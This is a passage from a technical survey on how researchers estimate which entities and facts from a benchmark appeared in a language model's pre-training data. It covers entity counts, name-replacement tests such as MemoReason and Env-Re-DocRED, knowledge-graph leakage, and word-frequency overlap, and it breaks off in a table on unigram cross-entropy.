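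An entity linker can choose only among the entities in its knowledge base, so it will either miss a person who has no entry or confuse them with a namesake who has one. *LMEnt* reports three errors in a manual check of 112 annotated mentions. In one, the linker matched "March Ahead", the slogan of a Bangladeshi political movement, to *Happy End*, a 1929 musical, with a confidence score of 0.93. This link would make the musical count as covered even if the corpus never mentioned it. The 2.7% error rate does not include missed mentions, because the check sampled only mentions that had been annotated.

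### Entity search compared with string search

For a larger comparison, the developers took 1,000 entities of varying frequency and retrieved chunks for each one, first with the annotations and then with string search. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to judge whether the chunks referred to the entity. The annotations produced more correct chunks than string search for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the kind of string search.

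String search did worse when it included alternative names from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, the names listed for Buffalo include "City of Light", which usually means Paris. As the number of retrieved chunks grew, the share that were correct stayed at 97% or higher with the annotations, but fell to 84% in a case-sensitive search for the main name and to 27% in a case-insensitive search for all names.

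For rare entities, the annotations found only a few more correct chunks than string search, but these can be a large share of all the chunks that mention such an entity. For entities of middling frequency, the annotations found at least 20 more in 40% of cases. String search was most competitive for frequent entities, where it usually found 1 to 25 fewer correct chunks. Gemini judged at most 100 chunks per method for each entity, so when both methods find thousands, this comparison shows what share of the chunks is correct, but not which method finds more.

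String search sometimes found no chunks for a moderately frequent entity. This is a serious error for a coverage figure because a fairly well-known entity would count as unseen.

Researchers still use exact matching because it is fast. In *LUMOS*, a study of how exposure in training affects a model's answers, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of OLMo 2 for exact names and defined a rare entity as one that appears exactly once. A name that occurs once in such a corpus is rare, but the entity may be common under another name.

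### Counts and accuracy in LMEnt

*LMEnt* also tested how well different counts predict accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities of varying popularity. The counts were the number of chunks that mention a question's subject, its answer or both, and the Wikipedia page views for each entity. The number of chunks that mention both tracked accuracy best, which agrees with Kandpal and colleagues. The *LMEnt* models answered at most 7.4% of all the questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together.

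Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 shared chunks, but size made little difference on facts with fewer. Christoph and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models did better on facts with fewer than 1,024 shared sentences. The two results are compatible if most of the gain Christoph and colleagues found came from facts with several hundred shared sentences.

The type of mention may also matter. Among facts with more than 1,000 shared chunks, the model more often answered correctly when a larger share of the chunks referred to both entities by name. A count that gives "he" the same weight as "Donald Trump" may overstate how much a model could learn. This is only a correlation, and the developers suggest testing it by replacing pronouns with names in the training text.

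The counts of shared chunks also correlated with the accuracy of three models from other developers, including Pythia-1.4B, although those models were trained on much larger and more varied corpora. A count can evidently predict a model's accuracy even when it doesn't come from that model's training data.

### The same fact under another name

Counting all of an entity's names together makes sense only if a model can use what it learned under one name to answer a question that uses another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* with a dataset called RedirectQA. It takes alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Each of its 14,672 facts has one question that uses the article's title and at least one other, with the same answer, that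 uses an alias, an abbreviation, a different spelling or a common mistake. Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ when asked for his occupation, but it answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

In a preliminary test on PopQA questions, replacing an entity's article title with another name switched Pythia-12B's answer between right and wrong in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. The model answered 49% correctly with the title and 34% with the other name. Most switches were from right to wrong, but in 608 pairs the model was right only with the other name. In tests of 13 models on RedirectQA, small spelling changes made the least difference, while aliases and abbreviations made the most.

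Nishida and colleagues then asked whether surface frequency or entity frequency predicts accuracy better. Surface frequency is the number of times the corpus uses a particular name for the entity, and entity frequency is the total over all its names. If a corpus mentions The New York Times 900 times by its full name and 100 times as "NYT", the surface frequencies are 900 and 100, and the entity frequency is 1,000 whichever name the question uses.

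They counted mentions with DBpedia Spotlight, the entity linker that Kandpal and colleagues used. For Pythia they ran it on The Pile, and for OLMo 2 on a random 10% of the documents in its main pre-training corpus, OLMo Mix 1124. Such a sample is adequate for comparing common entities but would be poor for measuring coverage, because an entity that appears in five documents has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being absent from a 10% sample.

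The two frequencies tend to rise together, so the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly each is associated with accuracy after controlling for the other. They used the logarithm of each frequency.

| Model and name in the question | Entity frequency | Surface frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, article title | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B, other name | 0.146 | 0.064 |
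| OLMo-2-32B, article title | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo-2-32B, other name | 0.065 | 0.114 |

When the question uses the article title, only entity frequency has a clear association with accuracy. This suggests that text calling the newspaper "NYT" helps a model answer questions about *The New York Times*. When the question uses another name, both frequencies are associated with accuracy. An entity count is therefore a reasonable choice for a test that uses standard names, but it may overstate how familiar the questions are in a test full of nicknames or initials. All of these associations are weak. Even a partial correlation of 0.148 explains only about 2% of the remaining variation, so neither frequency predicts individual answers well.

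As in Kandpal's study, the researchers excluded combinations of fact and name with a count of zero, which left 4,284 of 30,560 (14%) for The Pile. This percentage does not measure entity coverage, because every subject in RedirectQA has a Wikipedia article and The Pile contains English Wikipedia. Most of the missing combinations probably involve unusual names or linker failures.

### A famous and an obscure entity in one fact

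A model can answer two questions about the same pair of entities differently even when the questions have identical counts. He, He and colleagues (2025) asked models to confirm facts that hold in both directions in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*. OLMo2-13B agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona.

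The researchers searched Dolma for every known name of each entity and added up the counts. They then selected facts that link an entity occurring at least 100,000 times to one occurring fewer than 1,000 times. The table shows the share of these facts that OLMo2-32B confirmed when asked a yes-or-no question.

| Relation | Famous entity first | Obscure entity first |
|---|---|---|
| Married to | 70.9% | 45.0% |
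| Sibling of | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Twinned with (towns) | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Borders | 14.7% | 14.1% |

The difference for borders was not statistically significant. When both entities were famous, order made no significant difference for any of the four relations. He and colleagues suggest that famous entities are more often the subject of a sentence, so models learn facts about them in that order, but they did not test this explanation. Because all the test statements were true, the model could simply be more willing to agree with any sentence that starts with a famous name. The researchers would need to include false statements to rule this out.

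The counts are rough. Searching for every known name was the least precise method in the LMEnt comparison. The researchers also searched Dolma 1.7, whereas Nishida and colleagues name OLMo Mix 1124 as the pre-training corpus of OLMo 2. Even for a fully open model, a published count may therefore come from a related corpus rather than the one its developers used.

### Counts from other sources

Researchers who cannot search a model's training data often use a substitute, and some treat an entity as rare if it appears in few Wikidata facts. He et al. found a correlation of only 0.291 between the logarithms of Wikidata and Dolma counts, and concluded that Wikidata can be an inaccurate guide to training data. They are probably right, but some of the disagreement may come from the Dolma counts, because the count for an obscure person with a common name includes mentions of everyone else with that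 name.

Search engines seem to do much better. In *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024) ranked about 2,000 phrases from a test of ultra-fine entity typing by their Google hits and by their occurrences in several corpora. Ultra-fine entity typing is the task of giving an entity a very specific label, such as "ex-president" for Barack Obama. The rank correlation between Google hits and corpus occurrences was between 0.95 and 0.96 for C4, The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma. It was 0.58 for BookCorpus, a much smaller collection in which many of the phrases never occur. Google hits are therefore a good substitute for string counts, but neither necessarily counts entities correctly. On both Google and Dolma, a search for "Buffalo" counts mentions of the team and the city together.

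Deshmukh and colleagues also removed each phrase from ten sentences and calculated the probability that BERT would restore it. BERT's training data consisted of BookCorpus and English Wikipedia. Its probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.571 with counts in BookCorpus but 0.891 with counts in Dolma, which other researchers assembled years later. Dolma includes Wikipedia, but most of its text was not in BERT's training data.

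BERT cannot have learned these phrases from Dolma. The correlation is high because large corpora rank entities in much the same order, as Kandpal and colleagues also found for pairs of entities. Once two rankings are this similar, anything that correlates strongly with one has to correlate with the other. If Google hits have a correlation of *a* with Dolma counts and *b* with BERT's probabilities, the correlation between Dolma counts and BERT's probabilities must be at least:

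ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Here *a* is 0.961 and *b* is 0.885, so the minimum is 0.72, regardless of BERT's training data. A high correlation between a corpus and a model's performance is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from that corpus. Better evidence would come from entities that are common in one corpus and rare in another, or from changing the training data, as Kandpal and colleagues did by removing documents.

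Phrase length may also explain part of the correlation. The probability of restoring a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.5 for a one-token phrase and about 0.0002 for a 12-token phrase. Long phrases are also rare in any corpus. The rarest group in this test averages 11.6 tokens and includes "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force", while the most frequent group averages 1.2 tokens and includes "the film".

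The same caution applies to the typing results, because the rare phrases may be harder to label. The F1 of Qwen3-32B, a recent language model, fell from 48.9 on the most frequent group to 39.9 on the rarest, which the researchers attribute to gaps in what models learn during pre-training. But the F1 of an older neural network, whose only pre-trained part was its word vectors, fell further, from 31.7 to 19.4.

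### What outsiders can compute for closed models

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 30 models with results from before September 2024 and found public information on overlap for nine. Four of these, Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2, had open training data. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer had published overlap analyses for their models, and Apple had described how it filtered test data out of its training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not count because Google had reported too little about its method, and Anthropic had published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the researchers contacted developers, three more provided information. Developers have since replaced these models, so the survey does not show what they disclose now.

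Even published overlap statistics rarely help measure entity coverage, because developers usually report how much of a test shares strings of text with the training data, not which entities the training data mentions. Zhang and colleagues also describe checks that need no access to the training data, such as asking a model to complete a test item from its opening words. These checks can show that a model has memorised a test, but not that a particular name appeared in its training data.

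An outsider can sometimes find a minimum and maximum for a closed model's entity coverage. If the developer has confirmed that the training data includes Wikipedia, the share of test entities that Wikipedia mentions is a minimum, because adding more text cannot remove an entity. Entities first named after the developer collected the data cannot appear in it, so excluding them gives a maximum. Suppose Wikipedia mentions 70 of a test's 100 entities, and five others are companies founded too late to be in the data. Coverage is then between 70% and 95%, provided that the developer did not filter out any of the relevant Wikipedia pages. An outsider could use Google hits to rank the 25 uncertain entities by how likely they are to appear, but not to determine which ones are missing.

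Dates are less useful for questions about new events, because the people and places involved may predate the event. Ye and colleagues took their unseen questions from events after 25 March 2025, the date they give as the release cutoff for OLMo 2. The largest model answered about 44% of these correctly, compared with 80% to 83% of questions based on its training data. Part of this gap comes from how they chose the questions. To avoid contamination, they removed every question that any of three OLMo 2 models had answered correctly in an earlier open-ended test, which they acknowledge biases the set towards questions the models get wrong.

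An outsider can also group a test's entities by how often they appear in a public corpus and compare a closed model's accuracy across the groups. The groups should be roughly right because large corpora rank entities similarly. The comparison would help forecast how the model will do on obscure names, but it could not establish whether those names were in its training data.

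## Replacing names in knowledge graphs and documents

Researchers run a model before and after replacing the names in a test, and interpret any drop in the score as the part that depended on prior knowledge of the original names. This method doesn't require access to the training text, whereas counting names in a corpus does.

The simplest items are the triples in a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (Johann Bernoulli, was born in, Basel). Suppose researchers rename Bernoulli "Marie Curie" and Basel "Lake Victoria" throughout the graph. The triple becomes (Marie Curie, was born in, Lake Victoria), and every other fact about either entity changes to match. A program that uses only the pattern of links will do as well as before, but one that has memorized where Bernoulli was born will lose its advantage.

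Names can also be replaced in a passage. An encyclopedia might state that France had a short-lived Fourth Republic after its liberation in 1944, and that Charles de Gaulle founded the Fifth Republic in 1958. The gap between the liberation and the Fifth Republic is 14 years. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) includes what is evidently a fictitious version of this passage, in which a country called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and Tarvien Molquesp forms the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. The gap, and so the correct answer, is now 11 years.

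A name in a passage connects it to what the reader already knows and shows which sentences are about the same thing. Name replacement is meant to remove the connection to prior knowledge while keeping the links between sentences, so the new names have to be consistent.

### Swapped and scrambled names in a knowledge graph

Knowledge graphs are never complete, so researchers build programs that predict missing links. Given (Johann Bernoulli, was born in, ?), the program ranks the possible answers. A common score is Hits@10, the share of test questions for which the program ranks the right entity in the top ten. Older methods such as TransE learn only from the graph's links, not from entity names. Newer methods feed each entity's name and a short description to a pre-trained language model. They usually score higher, but the missing fact may have been in the model's pre-training data.

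In *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?*, Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues (2023) made several versions of three knowledge graphs to separate remembering from inferring. The links were the same in every version.

| Version | Entity names | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Original | Original |
| Virtual World | Swapped among entities | Original, with the names in them swapped to match |
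| Anonymized Entities | Random strings | Original, with the same random strings in place of names |
| Inconsistent Descriptions | Original or swapped | Real descriptions that no longer fit the graph |
| Fully Anonymized | Original or random strings | Random strings |

The researchers also changed relation names, both alone and together with entity names. They trained each method twice on each version, once from pre-trained weights and once from random weights, which contain no knowledge.

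A hypothetical example shows why both comparisons are needed. Suppose a method scores 60% on Base with pre-trained weights and 45% without them, while on Virtual World it scores 50% with them and 43% without. Pre-training then adds 15 points with the real names and 7 with swapped ones. Those 7 points must come from a more general ability, such as reading the descriptions, because the graph now contains different facts and the model cannot have remembered the missing ones. The other 8 points are an estimate of how much knowing the real entities added.

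Sakai and colleagues tested four methods on WN18RR, which links English words and meanings, and FB15k-237, which contains facts from the Freebase database. On the unaltered data (Base), all four did better with pre-trained weights. Changing the entity names lowered their scores. When the descriptions were useless as well, models that started from random weights did about as well as the pre-trained ones or better. Without pre-trained weights, the newer methods did no better than TransE. They conclude that models do learn to infer links from pre-training, but that most of the improvement comes from the text of the names and descriptions.

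The clearest sign of remembered facts came from Wikidata5m, a graph of 4.6 million entities, where pre-training gave an unusually large advantage only when both the names and the descriptions were unchanged. However, the researchers could run only one method on this graph, SimKGC, and trained it for a single pass through the data. Such short training puts a model with random weights at a disadvantage, but it does so in every version of the graph, so it does not easily explain why the advantage was large only with the original text.

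Some of the drops have nothing to do with memory, because scrambling the descriptions also removes answers that a model could have copied. In 15% of WN18RR's test questions, the description of the entity in the question contains the answer. Changing the relation names made hardly any difference. More than half of WN18RR's entities have only one kind of relation, so a model can often guess which entities belong together without considering how they are related.

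Pre-training can also make the changed versions harder to learn. KGT5, a method that writes out its answer instead of choosing from a list, learned poorly from pre-trained weights when entity names were swapped or replaced with random strings, even after many passes through the data. The same network learned better when it started from random weights. With swapped names, facts learned in pre-training may have interfered with the new ones. Random strings don't contradict those facts, so the more likely problem there is that pre-training had taught the model to write real words. In either case, the drop in performance reflects more than the loss of useful knowledge.

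Sakai and colleagues also gave two larger language models, Vicuna-13B and Llama2-13B, 100 candidate answers per question without training them on the graphs. The models did well with real names and much worse once the entity names changed, which is good evidence that the original scores relied on knowledge from pre-training. The drop is little help in judging whether the models can infer links, because nobody had told them how the names had changed, and the researchers point out that even the best model could not be expected to beat chance without that information.

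They regard using pre-trained weights as a way of cheating and recommend evaluating these methods without them. That makes sense if the aim is to measure inference from the graph. Someone filling gaps in a public database has no reason to mind if the model remembers the missing fact. But the model is unlikely to have read the facts in a company's private graph, so the ordinary score could greatly overestimate its performance there.

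### Test facts in the pre-training graphs

Some models pre-train on knowledge graphs instead of text, and their overlap is easier to check. In *SEMMA*, Arun, Kumar and colleagues (2025) examined 54 datasets used to test two such models, ULTRA and their own SEMMA. At test time, each model receives a test graph of known facts and predicts missing ones. In 30 of the 54 datasets, at least one fact from the test graph was also in the three graphs used for pre-training. Many of these datasets come from the same few sources, such as Freebase and WordNet.

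The paper distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Suppose the question is (Westlife, record label, ?) and the answer is Sony Music. Direct leakage means that the pre-training graphs contained the triple with the answer. Indirect leakage means that they contained other facts from the test graph, such as Westlife's home country, which may help a model predict the answer but do not state it. The figure of 30 is the number of datasets whose test graphs share at least one triple with the pre-training graphs, not the number whose answers leaked.

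Arun and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 22 datasets without leakage. (Subtracting 30 from 54 leaves 24, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

| Datasets | ULTRA, Hits@10 | SEMMA, Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| 22 without leakage | 50.3% | 50.8% |

SEMMA still leads on the 22 datasets, but only by half a point, and scores vary by about a point between training runs. The lower averages do not show how much leakage helped, since these datasets may be harder.

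Changing entity names would not reveal this overlap, because neither model takes them as input and the scores would stay the same. For the same reason, the models may gain less from the overlap than a language model would. SEMMA has only about 227,000 parameters and stores nothing about particular entities, so it can hardly memorise that Westlife recorded for Sony. It could still have learned patterns peculiar to Freebase or WordNet.

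### Other real names in Wikipedia passages

Replacing names in documents takes more care, because a passage may no longer make sense if a song takes the name of a city. In 2024, Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, automated the process for Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia passages. The task is to find every relation between the entities in a passage, such as which band performed a song. Their program did the following for each entity:

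1. It linked the entity to its entry in Wikidata and looked up its type, such as "boy band" for Westlife.
2. It found other entries of the same type with at least as many alternative names.
3. It picked one at random and replaced each form of the old name with a different form of the new one. "Sony Music" became "Matador Records", for example, and "Sony" became "Matador".

The program renamed about 93% of the entities, and the researchers called the new test Env-Re-DocRED. The best model's F1 fell from 79.3 to 57.0, mostly because of lower recall. One BERT-based model's precision fell only from 85% to 82%, but its recall fell from 66% to 37%. It mostly missed relations between unfamiliar names rather than predicting false ones. The loss was greatest when the two entities never appeared in the same sentence and the model had to combine information from several places.

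The new entities are less well known than the originals, with a median of 13 Wikidata facts mentioning them compared with 81. Their names are also rarer in the task training set, which contains 27% of the original mentions but only 7% of the new ones. The drop therefore combines the effects of losing knowledge from pre-training and losing associations from fine-tuning, such as the link between a band's name and the "performer" relation it always occurs with.

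In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues added renamed copies of the training passages and trained the models to give the same answers for both copies. They used none of the test's new names in this training. The best model's F1 rose to 68.9 on Env-Re-DocRED and slipped to 77.5 on the original test, so the gap between the two shrank from 22 points to less than 9. Most of the original drop seems to have come from habits that the model learned in fine-tuning, which different training could correct.

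GPT-4 Turbo, which was given only three solved examples, fell from 32.4 to 23.1. Fine-tuning on the training set cannot explain this drop, so knowledge from pre-training is a more plausible cause. The drop could also occur because the new passages contain false statements about real things, such as crediting a song to a band that never recorded it. A model may be less likely to report a relation that contradicts what it learned in pre-training.

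### Invented names in MemoReason

Invented names avoid this conflict. MemoReason consists of the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each. Every article has ten fictitious versions with different names, numbers and dates. The researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure the new names did not exist. Written rules keep the numbers consistent, so if a passage reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new figures must also add up. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the material, and 15 people checked it over about 200 hours. Almost half of the questions and answers needed changes.

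The questions fall into three classes. Variant answers change with the names and numbers. For example, an answer of 14 years for France becomes 11 years for Velanthor. Invariant answers stay the same, such as the political system, which is semi-presidential in both passages. The remaining questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should refuse to answer them.

The table shows the accuracy of nine models on all the questions and how much their accuracy on reasoning questions changed when the passages became fictitious. Reasoning questions require arithmetic, working with dates or some other inference. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

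| Model | All questions, factual | All questions, fictitious | Variant answers, change | Invariant answers, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | −7.8* | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | −8.0* | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | −6.6* | −1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | −7.0* | −3.3* |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1% | 86.3% | −6.5* | −4.2* |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | −6.5* | −0.5 |
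| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | −8.1* | −3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | −6.6* | +1.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | −7.8* | −6.0* |

Tighidet and colleagues found little evidence for the simple explanation that models skip the passage and recall the real answer. If they did, their wrong answers to fictitious questions would often be the real facts, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real ones. When OLMo-3-7B-Instruct got the Velanthor question wrong, for example, it answered 9, not 14.

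This result alone is weak evidence, because nothing in a passage about Velanthor would lead a model to use memorized facts about France. The researchers therefore ran a better test on four models, keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. A model that relied on memorized facts would often give the old answer, but old answers still made up only about 2% to 3% of the errors. Models evidently do not ignore a passage that contradicts what they learned in pre-training. They could still use memorized facts to support their reading when the passage agrees with those facts, as it does in the factual version.

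The difference between variant and invariant answers is harder to explain. In the factual version, a model might know both that the Fifth Republic dates from 1958 and that it is semi-presidential. The fictitious version removes both advantages, so the loss of remembered facts should lower both scores, as should any general difficulty in reading about unfamiliar things. The larger drop for variant answers suggests that the new answers themselves are harder to produce. Strange names may be harder to reproduce, or the new sums harder to do. Invariant answers may also be easier to guess.

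Accuracy also fell in all nine models, by 2 to 9 points, on variant questions that ask only for something the passage states outright, so the drop is not specific to reasoning. On reasoning questions with variant answers, the drop ranged only from 6.5 to 8.1 points, though the models differ greatly in size and accuracy. One possible reason is that some questions became harder for everyone or were given a wrong answer key, since any mistake in the rules for calculating new answers affects only the fictitious versions. One of the researchers' checks found problems in 15 questions, which they corrected. Testing people on both versions would show how much harder the fictitious one is.

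Having a model write out its reasoning does not prevent the effect. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons before answering, beat OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.0 points on factual reasoning questions and by 12.6 on fictitious ones, so the gap between factual and fictitious scores was 2.4 points wider for the Think model.

### Numbered labels in place of names

To protect people's privacy, companies often remove names from documents before a language model processes them. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the performance of five models on eleven benchmarks. A program replaced each name with a numbered label, so that every "London" in a text might become LOC-1 and every "Berlin" LOC-2. After the model answered, the researchers restored the original names and scored the answer as usual.

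Scores fell by a few points on most benchmarks. The table shows two extremes, RGB and MuSR. RGB tests whether a model can answer questions from retrieved documents, some of which are irrelevant. MuSR tests multi-step reasoning about invented stories, such as murder mysteries.

| Model | RGB, names | RGB, labels | MuSR, names | MuSR, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 80 | 32 | 70 | 70 |
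| Qwen2.5-72B | 82 | 38 | 75 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69 | 34 | 63 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 63 | 39 | 62 | 59 |
| Teuken-7B | 53 | 31 | 52 | 54 |

Both benchmarks mention names often, an average of 79 times per item in RGB and 67 in MuSR. The difference probably comes from what the names contribute. A suspect in one of MuSR's invented murder mysteries doesn't exist outside the story, so a label works as well as a name. In RGB, a model may need to know what a name refers to in order to tell which documents are relevant.

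However, memory is unlikely to explain all of the RGB collapse. The documents are supposed to contain the answers, so a model should still find many of them by matching labels. The program that inserts the labels misses about 9% of the names, which can break the connection between a question and its document. Such errors have more chances to occur in RGB, where an item has about 35 distinct entities, compared with 9 in MuSR.

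Deußer and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between the drop on a benchmark and its number of entities, but the result depends on how the correlation is calculated. For GPT-4o mini, the published scores give an ordinary correlation of about 0.92 between the drop and the number of distinct entities. This is entirely due to RGB, which has by far the largest drop and the most distinct entities. Without RGB, the correlation is about −0.07, so among the other ten benchmarks the number of names does not predict how much the model depends on them.

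The researchers also conclude that more capable models rely more on names, since Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average and Teuken-7B lost only 2.3. But Teuken-7B scored close to zero on two benchmarks with the original names, so its scores there could hardly drop further. On RGB, all five models scored between 31 and 39 after labels replaced the names, so the models with the highest original scores necessarily lost the most.

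Removing names even raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 70 to 78 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The researchers suggest that some names cue false claims that appeared often in the model's training data. A small average drop on a benchmark may therefore reflect some questions becoming harder while others became easier.

### Removing names before pre-training

The experiments above change the test, but Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) changed the pre-training text in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They used a program to find the names in up to 20 billion tokens of text and replaced them with labels such as PERSON184. A name kept the same label throughout a document but not across documents, so a model could follow a story about a person without collecting facts about them. They left numbers and dates unchanged. For comparison, they also trained models of the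 same design on the original text.

In closed-book tests, the models trained without names scored close to chance at every size. They did better than the ordinary models when the text they were given contained the necessary information. The table shows results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on each task. FEVER tests whether a model can judge if evidence supports a claim, and HaluBench tests whether it can detect unsupported answers. The table gives F1 scores for FEVER and accuracies for the other tests.

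| Test | Trained with names | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions, with text | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| FEVER | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| HaluBench | 70.4 | 80.3 |

These models had seen labels throughout their training, unlike those in MemoReason, which read worse without the familiar names. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict. Some of the drop in other experiments may come from meeting an unfamiliar kind of name rather than from losing facts about a familiar one.

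The labels may also make reading easier. "PERSON184" is marked as a person, so a model answering a "who" question can ignore every place and company. Cohen and colleagues report that the trends were stable when they varied the use of labels at test time, some evidence against this explanation. The models are also very small by current standards, and the ordinary ones had little chance to learn many facts.

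In a check of 50 documents, the program missed 10% to 13% of the mentions. If it misses each mention independently with a probability of 13%, an entity with 20 mentions has a 94% chance of keeping at least one. Entity coverage could therefore remain high even after the program replaces most mentions. Facts are much easier to remove, because a sentence that connects two entities keeps both names only about 1.7% of the time (0.13 × 0.13). In practice the misses are not independent, and the researchers think most of the surviving names are rare.

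Near-chance accuracy in closed-book tests does not show that so few surviving names teach a model almost nothing if the names in the questions were also replaced, as they usually are. No model can answer "Where was PERSON184 born?" without a text to consult, so the models would have scored close to chance whatever they had learned. A stricter test would leave the names in the questions.

### Conflicts, strange names and lost information

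Performance can thus drop after name replacement for reasons other than the loss of remembered facts. How much each reason matters depends on the kind of replacement.

Conflict with known facts is a problem when the new names are real, as in Virtual World and Env-Re-DocRED, or when only some of the names change. Tighidet and colleagues measured its effect by replacing between 10% and 90% of the entities in their passages. In six of the seven models they tested this way, accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% of the entities were new, and rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points when all of them were. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 95.7% with no replacements, 91.9% at 80% and 92.3% at 100%. Mixing real and invented facts therefore seems to do some extra harm, but much less than replacing the familiar content does. The recovery is small enough to be partly due to chance.

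The main concern with random strings and numbered labels is that such strange names may themselves lower scores. Strange names cannot be the only cause of a drop, because scores on Env-Re-DocRED fell by more than 20 points with ordinary names of bands, songs and companies. Changes to numbers and dates can also lower scores, so a drop in MemoReason is not purely an effect of names. In a test with invariant answers, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and almost nothing when only the numbers and dates did. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed and showed no significant loss when only the names did.

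Replacement also sometimes removes information that a question needs. One question in the study by Deußer and colleagues states that the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40 and asks what happened to its value. The program replaced both amounts with labels, which made the question unanswerable, so the model's error on it provides no information about the model. In another question, about solar eclipses, the Earth and the Sun became LOC-1 and LOC-2. A careful reader could still choose the option in which the Moon blocks one from the other, but GPT-4o mini no longer did, which suggests that it depended on familiar wording.

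How names are replaced can matter more than their removal. On MuSR, GPT-4o mini scored 70 when each person had a distinct label, 58 when people of the same type shared a label, and 52 when a single marker replaced every name. The stories are invented, so the model had no prior knowledge of the people in them, and it scored lower because it could no longer tell them apart.

### When the score does not fall

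A model's score can stay the same after name replacement even when the names were in its pre-training data. MemoReason takes its passages from Wikipedia articles about famous topics, which almost certainly appeared in the pre-training data of all nine models tested. On reasoning questions with invariant answers, six of the nine still showed no significant drop. The models could answer these questions without prior information about the entities.

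The size of a drop does not reliably indicate how often a corpus mentions the names either. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data is public, Tighidet and colleagues compared each passage's drop with the average number of times its names occurred in that data. The correlation was −0.10, not significantly different from zero. The comparison has limited power because all the topics are famous, and one very common name, such as that of a large country, can dominate a passage's average.

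An unchanged score after names are replaced also does not show that a model never used its memory. Suppose a model recalls the answer when it recognises the topic and reads the passage carefully only when it does not. If it reads well, it will score the same on both versions, even though it answered the original questions from memory. Name replacement measures how much a model needs its knowledge of the names, which can be less than how much it uses that knowledge. The experiment with lettered entity labels has a similar limit.

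## Word and phrase overlap across whole benchmarks

Names make up only a small part of most tests. To see how closely a whole benchmark resembles a corpus, researchers can compare all of the benchmark's words with those in the corpus, or search the corpus for phrases from the benchmark. Neither method requires editing the test, but researchers need a model's scores to find out whether the overlap affects performance.

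### Word frequencies in four corpora

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* compares single words. The researchers trained models from scratch with about 400 million, 1.3 billion and 3.4 billion parameters, each on one of four collections of web text: C4, OpenWebText, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu are newer and better regarded, and FineWeb-Edu's developers selected educational pages. In each comparison the models had the same design, training method and amount of text, so only the corpus differed. OpenWebText is so small that only the smallest models used it. The researchers then tested the models on ten benchmarks, including tests of school science, everyday physical problems and choosing how a description continues.

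Their measure is unigram cross-entropy, or UCE. A unigram is a single word. Write Q(w) for the share of the benchmark's running words that are the word w, and P(w) for the same share in the corpus. Then, adding over every word in the benchmark:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Unigram cross-entropy (UCE) is the cross-entropy of a language model that ignores context and gives each word a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus. Suppose three-quarters of the words in a benchmark are "ice" and the rest are "melts". In one corpus, "ice" is one word in 1,024 and "melts" is one in 4,096, so the UCE is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 12 = 10.5 bits per word. In a second corpus, each is one word in 4,096, so the UCE is 12 bits per word. Both corpora contain both words, but the first has a lower UCE because "ice" is more common in it.

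The table gives the results on two benchmarks for the largest models, which trained on 60 billion tokens. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description.

| Benchmark | Corpus | Words found in corpus | UCE, bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | FineWeb-Edu | 99.99% | 11.19 | 73.7% |
| ARC-Easy | DCLM | 99.99% | 11.55 | 70.2% |
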